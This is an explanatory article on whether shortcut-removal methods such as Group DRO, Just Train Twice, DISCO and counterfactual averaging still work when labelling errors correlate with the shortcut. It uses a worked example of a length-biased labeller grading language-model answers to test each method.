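# Do deconfounding methods still work when the shortcut is in the labels?

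## What does it mean for a shortcut to be in the labels?

Deconfounding methods in machine learning try to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't part of what those labels should measure. Researchers designed most of these methods for cases where the labels are correct and the problem lies in the model or in how the data was collected. But labels can also contain errors that correlate with the shortcut. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) gives a well-known example in which crowd workers disproportionately label Twitter posts in African American English as toxic, although speakers of the dialect understand them as harmless.

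Suppose someone wants to train a detector to flag a language model's wrong answers, using a few thousand questions and the model's answer to each. Ideally, the dataset would contain each answer's true label, correct or wrong. In practice, it contains a recorded label produced by a labeller, which may be a person, a rule, an automatic metric that compares the answer with a reference answer, or another AI model acting as a judge. If an answer's length predicts its recorded label, length is a shortcut feature, because correctness depends on what the answer asserts, not on how long it is.

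*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared several automatic labellers of this kind with human judgements of 450 answers, each judged by four annotators. One labeller, ROUGE-L (F1), scores the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference. Its scores depended heavily on length and favoured short answers, because words that aren't in the reference count against the answer. A correct answer with a sentence of added context can therefore score below the pass mark and be recorded as wrong. AlignScore, which uses a language model trained to compare texts, showed no such dependence. A label-side shortcut is a feature, such as length under ROUGE-L, that predicts the recorded label because the labeller's errors depend on it.

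### Four reasons why length might predict the label

Suppose long answers in a dataset are labeled "correct" more often than short ones, or a detector scores long answers higher. The cause of the pattern matters because deconfounding methods differ in how they use labels, and there are at least four possible causes.

The shortcut may be an accident of sampling. Perhaps the long answers came mostly from a strong model and the short ones from a weak one. Every label is then correct, and the link between length and label would disappear if someone collected the answers differently. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI judges, weakens this link by taking both answers in each pair from the same model. The two answers therefore tend to be about equally long, and a judge can gain little by looking at length.

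Bias can also be on the model's side, when the model relies on length more than correct labels on representative data would justify. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this model-side bias in AI judges by taking a judge's accuracy on test pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A positive gap means that the judge favors longer answers. The measure is valid only if the labels correctly identify the better answer. It applies to a judge being tested, but if someone trains another model on that judge's verdicts, the judge's bias toward length becomes an error in the new model's labels.

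Evidence that labellers err in one direction is easy to find. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that it was known in advance which items on a ten-item checklist each answer contained. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reviews work finding that judges without a reference answer also tend to over-credit wrong answers. This leniency can make length a shortcut only if the lenient mistakes are more common at one length than at another.

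Whether longer answers are harder to label correctly depends on the labeller. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 AI-written solutions to critical-thinking problems, seven of which had a planted error in the conclusion. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people caught the error 25% of the time in short solutions, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. With only seven faulty solutions across three length bands, one unusual question could shift these figures considerably, and the longest solution was only 150 words. Still, the figures don't suggest that people simply become easier to fool as answers get longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports no general rule for AI judges. Their accuracy generally fell with length on three of six datasets, and the overall relationship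 varied between datasets.

Finally, length may carry real information about the true label. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six AI judges grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's and earned almost the same average mark, 0.868 against 0.875. Lin's explanation is that the judges were rewarding completeness, since within a question, the answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better.

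In mathematical reasoning, the link tends to run in the opposite direction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that two models' incorrect responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments), while their correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses were longer in nearly all the models it examined. The pattern held well below the maximum permitted length, so responses cut off at the limit can't fully explain it. A detector that took length into account on such problems would be using genuine evidence, even though being short is not part of what makes a proof correct.

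### Random errors and errors that follow the feature

Wrong labels are common, and most of them needn't involve a shortcut. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between label noise, which is any disagreement between recorded and intended labels, and label bias, which is systematic disagreement whose frequency or direction depends on the group or the annotation process. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) and *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) divide label errors more finely, by whether the chance of an error depends on nothing, on the true label only, or on both the true label and the example's features.

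A little algebra shows why the division matters. For answers of a given length, let *p* be the share that are truly correct, *a* the chance that the labeller accepts a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it rejects a correct one. The share *r* that the dataset records as correct is then

*r* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

If *a* and *b* are the same at every length, the gap between long and short answers in the recorded labels equals (1 − *a* − *b*) times the gap in the true labels. A labeller that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, whatever their length, would turn a true gap of 10 percentage points into a recorded gap of 7. Such errors weaken a real link between length and correctness, or reverse it if *a* + *b* is more than 1, but they can't create a link where none exists. But if *a* is higher for long answers, long answers will be marked correct more often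 even when *p* is the same for both.

Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in either of the two error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) use the same pair of rates in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, and give the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves a linear relation between the true and the recorded probabilities, in a model where the bias depends mainly on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

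The account above simplifies by assuming, as in the model that Wang and colleagues use, that two examples with the same group and true label are equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever their other differences. Real labelling errors probably depend on those differences too. An annotator may accept a long wrong answer because it is fluent, or because the mistake comes in the last line, and then length only partly explains the error.

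### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Medical imaging has supplied the clearest causal account of these differences. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, start from an underlying condition *Z*, such as a disease, which nobody observes directly. The condition affects the patient's scan, and it also affects the recorded diagnosis *Y*. The patient belongs to a group *A* (an age band, a sex, a hospital's location) and the group leaves its own traces in the scan. So the scan has two parts: *X_Z*, the features that the disease causes, and *X_A*, the features that reveal the group. The dataset is free of bias if *X_A* adds nothing to a prediction of *Y* that already uses *X_Z*:

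P(*Y* | *X_Z*, *X_A*) = P(*Y* | *X_Z*)

This condition fails if a causal path links the group to the disease, to the way the disease looks, or to the recorded diagnosis. Each path produces one of the three kinds of disparity in the account.

A prevalence disparity means that the disease is more common in one group's share of the data. The disparity can reflect a real effect, as when age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a good model should take that into account. It can also come from a skewed sample. In a set of skin-lesion images, race may predict the diagnosis only because some patients had less access to a dermatologist and never entered the dataset. When the data are answers instead of patients, a prevalence disparity means that the long answers in the dataset are actually correct more often, whether the cause is a real effect or a skewed sample.

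In a presentation disparity, the same condition looks different in different groups. Jones and colleagues describe an ultrasound dataset in which some regions refer patients later than others, so their scans show the disease at a more advanced stage. Errors in answers can similarly look different depending on the answer's length. A short answer may be just a wrong name, while a long one may contain one false clause among ten true ones.

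Label-side shortcuts are a form of annotation disparity, which arises when labellers apply different criteria to different groups. *No Fair Lunch* gives the example of a hypothetical collection of chest X-rays, where a language model extracts the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. The model does this better in English than in Spanish because it was trained on more English text, so patients in Spanish-reporting hospitals receive wrong labels more often. Those hospitals also use particular scanners, which leave marks on the images. An image classifier has no access to the reports, but it can recognise the scanner from these marks and use it to learn the pattern of labelling mistakes.

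Real report-labelling tools have uneven error rates, though the documented case concerns age, not language. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino et al., 2024) tested four tools on two chest X-ray datasets. Their overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3% (AuntMinnie, *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*), but the average error rate reached 15.8% for patients over 80 (EMJ, *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*). These rates don't separate false positives from missed findings, so we can't tell from them whether a model trained on the labels would learn to expect too much disease in old patients or too little.

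Some annotation disparities are legitimate. Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis, so two patients with the same scan may properly receive different diagnoses. A label-side shortcut is an annotation disparity that comes from error. Jones and colleagues reserve the three categories for dataset bias, which even a perfect model of the training data would reproduce, so model-side bias falls outside them. They add that a harmless mechanism and a harmful one can produce identical data.

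### A worked example

The simplest label-side shortcut involves two features, correctness and length, and one kind of labelling mistake. In this example, half of the answers are correct, half are long, and a long answer is as likely to be correct as a short one. The labeller's only mistake is to mark 60% of the wrong long answers as correct. For 1,000 answers, the counts are as follows.

| Length | True label | Answers | Recorded as correct | Recorded as wrong |
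|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Correct | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Long | Wrong | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Short | Correct | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Short | Wrong | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| All | | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |

So the dataset labels 400 of the 500 long answers (80%) and 250 of the 500 short ones (50%) as correct, although the true figure is 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which one group has clean labels and in the other the labeller gets every positive right but records 70% of the negatives as positive. The independence of length and truth also has a precedent. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) assume that students' potential is distributed equally across social groups while their grades, the recorded stand-in for it, are not. Any dependence between grades and group then counts as label bias. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge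 that the assumption may fail in practice, and where it does, a real difference between groups would count as bias too. Li and colleagues' definition compares error rates and doesn't have this problem, but applying it directly requires some knowledge of the true labels.

An error rate of 60% is well above the 10.4% that Zhu measured. It is a little below the rate in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, where participants missed about 69% of errors in long solutions. Those participants missed an even larger share in short solutions, while the labeller in the table misses none there. This sharp contrast between long and short solutions makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

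All 150 mistakes are long answers that the dataset records as correct, and they make up 37.5% of that group. Every answer recorded as wrong really is wrong. If the labeller had made the same number of mistakes by accepting 30% of wrong answers regardless of length, the dataset would record 65% of both long and short answers as correct, and length would not predict the label.

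## Where do deconfounding methods rely on the labels?

When a detector is trained on the 1,000 answers above, deconfounding methods can use each answer's text, length and recorded label, but not its true label. The recorded label can enter these methods at four points. Training uses it to calculate the loss, which is the measure of error to be reduced. It often helps define the minority groups that get extra weight. Some methods hold it fixed while measuring how much the output depends on the shortcut. Finally, researchers choose a method's settings by its performance on a validation set of held-out examples, which have their own labels.

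The calculations below use an idealised detector that can determine from the text whether an answer is really correct and how long it is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the detector would learn the proportion of each kind of answer that is labelled correct. It would give correct answers a 100% probability of being correct and wrong short answers 0%. Wrong long answers would get 60%, because 150 of those 250 are labelled correct.

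### Giving more weight to rare groups

One way to weaken a shortcut is to make the examples that contradict it count for more. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this with a method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). They divide the training set into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. This gives four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

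min_θ max_*g* (1/*n_g*) Σ_{*i* in *g*} ℓ(θ; *x_i*, *y_i*)

Here *n_g* is the number of examples in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on an example with input *x_i* and label *y_i*. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on each example in proportion to its group's weight.

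Weighting the groups during training raised accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds to 91.4%, from 63.7% with ordinary training. The gains depended on strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A model that fits every example has memorised every wrong label and has almost no loss in any group, so changing the weights makes little difference.

Group DRO uses the label *y* twice, in the loss and in the definition of the group *g*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes the method's reported gains to "ground-truth group labels". For the detector, each group label combines a word count, which anyone can verify, with the recorded label.

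A simpler alternative to Group DRO gives every group the same total weight. In the worked example, each of the 100 long answers recorded as wrong would count four times as much as each of the 400 recorded as correct, and length would no longer predict the recorded label. The detector's estimate for wrong long answers would improve from 60% to 27%, because the 100 upweighted labels are all accurate. But the 150 mislabeled answers would still have some influence, so the detector would still rate wrong long answers higher than wrong short ones.

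Group DRO itself would do slightly worse here. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that aiming for equal loss in every group assumes the groups have equal label noise. In the example, a perfect detector would disagree with 37.5% of the labels on long answers recorded as correct and with no labels elsewhere. Group DRO would therefore shift weight towards the group with the mislabelled answers. With the usual logarithmic loss, the estimate for wrong long answers would settle at about 34%.

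### Training alongside a model that knows only the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, which uses only the shortcut feature. They then train the main model by combining the two models' predictions. The combined probability of each label is proportional to *p* × *b*, where *p* is the main model's probability and *b* is the bias-only model's. Training adjusts *p* so that the combined prediction fits the labels, and afterwards the main model is used alone. Since the bias-only model already supplies whatever the shortcut can predict, the combined prediction should improve little if the main model learns the shortcut too.

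Both models learn from the recorded labels. In the example, a bias-only model would give long answers an 80% chance of being correct, or odds of 4 to 1. The dataset records 60% of wrong long answers as correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. To match those labels, the main model must supply the remaining factor, which is odds of 1.5/4, or a probability of 27%. Equal group weights gave the same figure.

Multiplying the two predictions is justified if the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, with an extra factor for how common each label is, which they leave out in practice. But label errors that depend on the shortcut break this independence. Among answers recorded as correct, every short one is truly correct but only 62.5% of the long ones are, so length and content are still related once the label is known.

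The paper treats the assumption as too strong even with good labels, and tests what happens when it fails. The test used sentence pairs with an added token that usually indicated which of three labels was correct, and a second token that showed when the first was unreliable. Where the first token was random, an unbiased model would have assigned a probability of 33% to the label that token indicated. The simple product assigned it 22.5%, because the main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction.

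Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, replaces log *b* with *g*(*x*) log *b* when it combines the predictions, where *g*(*x*) is a learned weight that can differ between examples. It brought the figure to 34.5%. However, *g* is learned from the same recorded labels as everything else, so it can learn where length predicts the labeller's verdict well, but not whether the verdict was right. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of models to counter length bias in reward models, and trains both on the same human preferences.

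### Upweighting what an early model gets wrong

The methods described so far need someone to identify the shortcut in advance. Two others look for bias-conflicting examples, whose labels go against the shortcut, among the examples that are hard for a model.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and collect its errors:

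*E* = {(*x_i*, *y_i*) : *f*(*x_i*) ≠ *y_i*}

They then train a second model in which each example in the error set *E* counts several times. In the Waterbirds dataset, images of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of *E*, which contained 87.5% of all such images. It mattered little which images from each group were in *E*, since worst-group accuracy only fell from 86.7% to 86% when the researchers swapped each example for a random one from the same group.

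The method always treats the recorded label as right, so it counts any disagreement between the first model and the label as an error. The effect on the detector depends on what the first model learned. If the first model judged long answers by their length and called them all correct, its errors among them would be the 100 recorded as wrong. Those labels are accurate, and counting them five times would cut the detector's estimate for wrong long answers from 60% to 23%. But if the first model judged answers by their content, its errors would be exactly the 150 mislabelled answers, and counting those five times would raise the estimate to 88%.

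*Learning from Failure* relies on the shortcut being learned first. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a deliberately biased network *f_B* and a second network *f_D* side by side. The loss for *f_B* gives more influence to examples whose labels it already predicts confidently, which strengthens its early habits. The second network learns from every example with a weight of

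*W* = *c_B* / (*c_B* + *c_D*)

*c_B* and *c_D* are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on the example. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If *f_B* gives that label 10% and *f_D* gives it 90%, the weight is 0.96. If *f_B* gives it 90% and *f_D* gives it 50%, the weight is 0.13. So the label affects both the weight and the loss that the weight multiplies.

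A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Nam and colleagues compare their observation with earlier work showing that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. They took the loss for *f_B* from research on noisy labels, where it serves to reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. *Learning from Failure* gives those same labels extra influence on the second network.

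*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) raises this problem for Just Train Twice, whose error set can include annotation errors that the second round of training amplifies. The paper proposes removing outliers from the error set before retraining. That may work for scattered mistakes, but a mistake that affects 60% of wrong long answers probably won't look like an outlier.

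Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, infer the shortcut more directly. They train a classifier whose output correlates strongly with what they call the true labels in the training set but relates differently to the labels in a comparison dataset. They then group examples by recorded label and inferred shortcut. The comparison helps when a correlation is an accident of sampling. But if the same labeller makes the same mistakes in both datasets, length may correlate equally strongly with the label in each, and would then look like a legitimate feature.

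### Penalising dependence on the feature

Decorrelation methods can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the model's output becomes more dependent on the shortcut feature. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, aim for an output *Ŷ* that is independent of the feature *B* once the label *Y* is known, written *Ŷ* ⊥ *B* | *Y*. Their training objective is

min_θ Σ *L*(*Y*, *Ŷ*) + λ · sDISCO(*Ŷ*, *B* | *Y*)

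where *L* is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a conditional distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

With only two possible labels, the calculation can treat each label separately. Start with the answers recorded as correct. For every pair of answers *k* and *l*, let *a_kl* be the distance between their outputs and *b_kl* the distance between their lengths. Then centre the distances:

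*A_kl* = *a_kl* − *ā_k* − *ā_l* + *ā*

Here *ā_k* is the average distance from answer *k* to all the answers, and *ā* is the average over all pairs. Centre the length distances in the same way to get *B_kl*. If *V*(*Ŷ*, *B*) is the average of *A_kl* × *B_kl* over all pairs, the penalty for this label is

*V*(*Ŷ*, *B*) / √[*V*(*Ŷ*, *Ŷ*) · *V*(*B*, *B*)]

The full penalty averages these values over the examples. For continuous labels, the method compares examples with similar labels instead of identical ones.

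Suppose four answers, two long and two short, have length coded as 1 or 0. If the long ones score 0.9 and the short ones 0.5, every product *A_kl* × *B_kl* equals 0.1, and so does the denominator, so the penalty is 1. If one answer of each length scores 0.9 and the other 0.5, half the products are 0.1 and half are −0.1, so they cancel and the penalty is 0.

The recorded label is used in *L* and also determines which answers the penalty compares. A perfect detector would output 1 for every truly correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Among the answers recorded as correct, its average output would be 0.625 for the long ones and 1 for the short ones. The penalty for that label would be about 0.19, even though the detector doesn't use length. A detector that reproduced the recorded labels exactly, including all 150 mistakes, would have an ordinary loss of 0. Its penalty would also be 0, because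 it would give the same output to every answer with the same recorded label.

A penalty that enforces unconditional independence, *Ŷ* ⊥ *B*, can be computed from the output and the feature alone. In this example it would be 0 for the perfect detector, because length and correctness are unrelated. Where they are related, the penalty would also remove genuine evidence. Fairness research uses both conditional and unconditional constraints.

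### Overlap

DISCO can compare long and short answers within a label only if the data for that label include both. Kavak and colleagues therefore require that P(*B* = *b* | *Y* = *y*) > 0 for every value of the feature and every label. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, must include at least a few waterbirds on land. If the label completely determines the feature, they argue, no method can separate the two using observational data without further guidance.

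A labeller's errors can remove overlap that exists in reality from the dataset. If the labeller in the example accepted all the wrong long answers instead of 60% of them, no long answers would be recorded as wrong, although half of them are. But overlap in the dataset is not evidence that the labels are right. When the labeller accepts 60% of the wrong long answers, each of the four combinations of length and recorded label still has at least 100 answers.

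### Subtracting the feature from a score

Some corrections leave the model alone and adjust its scores afterwards. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, apply one to uncertainty scores, which estimate how unsure a language model is about its output. They fit a straight line that predicts the score *u* from the output's length, *û* = α × length + β, and keep only the residual:

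*u*_deb = *u* − *û*

This needs scores and lengths but no labels. It also removes any linear trend that length has a right to, so the researchers use it where quality doesn't depend on length. In translation, they found almost no relation between length and three automatic quality metrics. But accuracy fell with length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AlignScore rose slightly with length on news summaries. For those tasks they fit a second line, *q̂*, which predicts quality from length, and put the quality trend back:

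*u*_deb = *u* − *û* − *q̂*

The quality scores come from labels or automatic metrics, so *q̂* can reintroduce the labeller's errors. In the worked example, the second formula would make long answers look 0.3 less uncertain than short ones, when the true difference is zero. The first formula also relies on labels, though less obviously, because Vashurin and colleagues used measured quality to decide where that formula was appropriate.

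*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids using labels. It treats a reward model's score as a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimates the bias by local regression. To do this, it assumes that the true difference in reward between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths.

Regression doesn't remove the need for overlap either. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects a benchmark by fitting a logistic regression with a length term to an AI judge's preferences, then setting that term to zero. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this procedure doesn't check for overlap. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how good they would be at the same length.

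### Averaging over edited copies

Another approach is to change the shortcut in the input and see how the score changes, rather than adjust the score for the shortcut. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make one copy of a text for each value of the shortcut *S*, changing only the shortcut, and take a weighted average of the model's predictions on the copies. In one task, a model grades mathematical solutions that end with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", and each copy contains a different possible opinion.

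The method needs no labels when someone applies it, but the model it corrects has already learned from labels. The authors set out exactly what they assume about them. In their data model, a text has label-relevant content *X_Y* and a shortcut *S*, and its joint distribution is

P(*Y*) · P(*S* | *Y*) · P(*X_Y* | *Y*) · P(*X* | *X_Y*, *S*)

Of the four factors, only the second, which links the shortcut to the label, may change between training and use, so the content that goes with each label has to stay the same.

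That assumption suits their experiments. For the grading task, they took solutions that people had already marked and added the opinions afterwards, so the opinions couldn't have influenced the marks. They fine-tuned six models on data where the opinion "incorrect" accompanied 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones, then reversed the association for testing. In the setting where the models learned to predict the input as well as the label, the average AUROC was 0.062. AUROC is the probability that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaging over the edits with equal weights raised it to 0.700.

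Under the data model, content and shortcut are independent given the label. Matton and colleagues prove that the model's log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), then split into two parts:

log-odds of the prediction = log-odds of *f**(*x*) + λ(*s*)

λ(*s*) = log [P(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 1) / P(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 0)]

Here *f**(*x*) is the probability of the label given the content alone, and λ is unrelated to the penalty strength in DISCO. The shortcut adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text that has it. Any fixed set of weights therefore preserves the ranking by *f**, although the probabilities may be wrong.

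If recorded labels are wrong in the shortcut's direction, the data model no longer describes them. In the model, the label comes first and shapes the text, but a labeller reads the text and then produces the label. Replacing the recorded labels in the example with true ones would change P(*X_Y* | *Y*) as well as P(*S* | *Y*), because about 23% of the answers recorded as correct have the content of wrong answers, and none of the truly correct ones do.

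The effect on the split is clearest when the detector is unsure about some answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct given its text, a detector trained on the recorded labels would output *p* for a short answer and *p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) for a long one.

| Probability from the text | Prediction if short | Prediction if long | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 68% | 2.14 |
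| 50% | 50% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 0.98 |

The split implies a shift of 1.39 in every row. The actual shift is largest for answers that look wrong, because those are the ones the labeller can wrongly accept. Uneven shifts could in principle be a sign that an assumption has failed, but an imperfect editor could also cause them.

Averaging the long and short versions equally gives 0.3 + 0.7*p*. This still ranks the answers correctly, even though the split has failed. But the probabilities are too high; an answer that is certainly wrong gets 30%. In this example, the average is also *f**, because the best predictor that ignores the shortcut still predicts the recorded label. The ranking is correct because the labeller's errors depend only on length and truth. If the labeller were also more likely to accept wrong answers that are fluent, changing the length wouldn't remove that error.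 Length is also much harder to edit than an attached opinion, since it's difficult to shorten an answer without removing some of its content.

### Which methods need a label for every example?

The methods differ in how much labelled data they need and whether the shortcut feature must be known. The table leaves out the validation set.

| Method | Recorded labels needed | Shortcut feature needed | Where the label enters |
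|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights, Group DRO | Every training example | Every training example | Loss; definition of groups |
| Bias-only model with product or Learned-Mixin | Every training example | Every training example | Losses of both models |
| Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice | Every training example | None | Loss; choice of examples to upweight |
| DISCO | Every training example | Every training example | Loss; variable held fixed |
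| Residual after regression on length | None | Every scored output | Nowhere in the formula |
| Residual with quality trend restored | Every example used to fit the trend | Every scored output | Quality trend |
| Averaging over edited copies | None for the correction | Its possible values | Original model's training |

A correction that uses no labels can still leave label errors in the score. If the score comes from a detector trained on recorded labels, subtracting a length trend removes only what length can predict, and leaves any other biases the detector learned from the labeller.

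### The validation set

Methods that don't need the shortcut feature for training usually need it for tuning, and much of what they achieve depends on the validation labels. Liu and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with both labels and groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice, and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. Both results are below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached when tuned for the worst group.

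If those labels come from the same labeller, a worse detector can score higher than a better one. In the worked example, a perfect detector would agree with only 62.5% of the labels on long answers recorded as correct, so that would be its worst-group accuracy. A detector that randomly called 27% of wrong long answers correct, and was otherwise perfect, would have a worst-group accuracy of about 73%.

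Kavak and colleagues select most of their models on "unbiased" validation data, which in this setting means data where the feature and the label are unrelated. Balancing the validation set wouldn't help, because making the four groups equal in size leaves the accuracy within each group unchanged, and the perfect detector would still score 62.5%. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data for the version of Learned-Mixin that needed tuning, so they chose its settings on the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat.

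A validation set can at least be small. Liu and colleagues cut their Waterbirds validation set to 119 images and still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. Checking that many labels by hand may be feasible even when relabelling the training set isn't.

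## When does forcing independence still recover the right answer?

A detector often has to either accept an answer as correct or reject it. Suppose again that the detector can determine from the text whether an answer is really correct and how long it is, but not which of the wrong long answers the labeller happened to accept. To agree with as many recorded labels as possible, it should give each kind of answer its majority recorded label. The labeller accepted 150 of the 250 wrong long answers, so the detector should accept all 250. It then accepts every answer that is correct or long, which agrees with 90% of the recorded labels but only 75% of the true ones. A detector that accepted only correct answers would agree with 85% of the recorded labels and 100% of the true ones, so ordinary training selects the worse detector.

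An independence constraint could reverse that choice by ruling out the detector that uses length. Fairness researchers have studied several such constraints, usually for groups of people. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier accepts. Equalized odds requires both the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that it accepts. In training, the true-positive and false-positive rates can only be computed from recorded labels.

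The table shows how four detectors do on the 1,000 answers. Pairs of figures are for long answers, then short ones.

| What the detector accepts | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Acceptance rate | Recorded true-positive rate | Recorded false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer that is correct or long | 90% | 75% | 100%, 50% | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Correct answers only | 85% | 100% | 50%, 50% | 0.625, 1 | 0, 0 |
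| Everything | 65% | 50% | 100%, 100% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Correct long answers and 62.5% of correct short ones | 75.6% | 90.6% | 50%, 31% | 0.625, 0.625 | 0, 0 |

Requiring equal acceptance rates for long and short answers rules out the detector in the top row and selects the right one, which accepts half the answers of each length. No other detector that meets this requirement matches more of the recorded labels. Raising both rates means accepting wrong answers of both lengths. Each extra long answer has a 60% chance of being recorded as correct, so accepting it gains 0.2 of a matching label on average, but each extra short answer loses a whole one. Lowering both rates means rejecting correct answers of both lengths, and each rejection loses one matching label.

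Requiring equal true-positive rates has the opposite effect. The detector that accepts every long answer passes, because it accepts everything recorded as correct at either length. The right detector fails because its true-positive rate is lower for long answers, which is also why it incurred DISCO's penalty. The constraint therefore leaves the ordinary result unchanged and would rule out the right detector even if someone found it.

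Requiring equal false-positive rates for long and short answers recovers the right detector. That detector accepts no answer recorded as wrong, so its rate is 0 for both lengths. The detector that accepts every long answer fails the requirement because its rate is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones.

Equalized odds combines a constraint that works with one that doesn't. The best detector it allows, shown in the bottom row, must reject 37.5% of the correct short answers at random to match the lower acceptance rate for correct long ones. It is more accurate on the true labels than the unconstrained detector (90.6% against 75%), but all its mistakes are on short answers, which the labeller labelled correctly.

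### Which recorded class can a constraint rely on?

A formula from Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explains these results. Let *c* be the share of a group's recorded positives that are really negative. If the labeller's errors depend only on the group and the true label, then within that group

recorded true-positive rate = (1 − *c*) × true true-positive rate + *c* × true false-positive rate

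Among long answers recorded as correct, *c* is 0.375. Against the true labels, the right detector has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, so its recorded rate is 0.625. A detector that accepts every long answer has true rates of 1 and 1, so its recorded rate is 1. The right detector's recorded rate is lower because it correctly rejects 150 answers in the contaminated class.

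The same reasoning applies to the recorded negatives, with *c* replaced by the share of them that are really positive. In the example, that share is 0 at both lengths, so the recorded false-positive rates equal the true ones. The labeller removed 150 wrong long answers from this class at random, so the 100 that remain are still a fair sample of wrong long answers.

Conditioning on a recorded class is safe when, in each group, that class is an uncontaminated sample of the true class. The right detector would also pass if both groups were contaminated at the same rate, since the formula would then lower the detector's rate equally in both groups.

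To use this rule, a developer needs to know which kind of error the labeller tends to make. The judge in Zhu's experiment sometimes accepted absent items but almost never rejected present ones. If its errors on whole answers followed that pattern, few of its rejections would be mistaken, and equal false-positive rates would be the safer constraint. A word-overlap metric that fails correct answers for adding context makes the opposite error, which favours equal true-positive rates. If a labeller makes both kinds of error on long answers and neither on short ones, both recorded classes contain mislabelled answers. The right detector would then fail both constraints, though it could still pass a test of equal acceptance rates.

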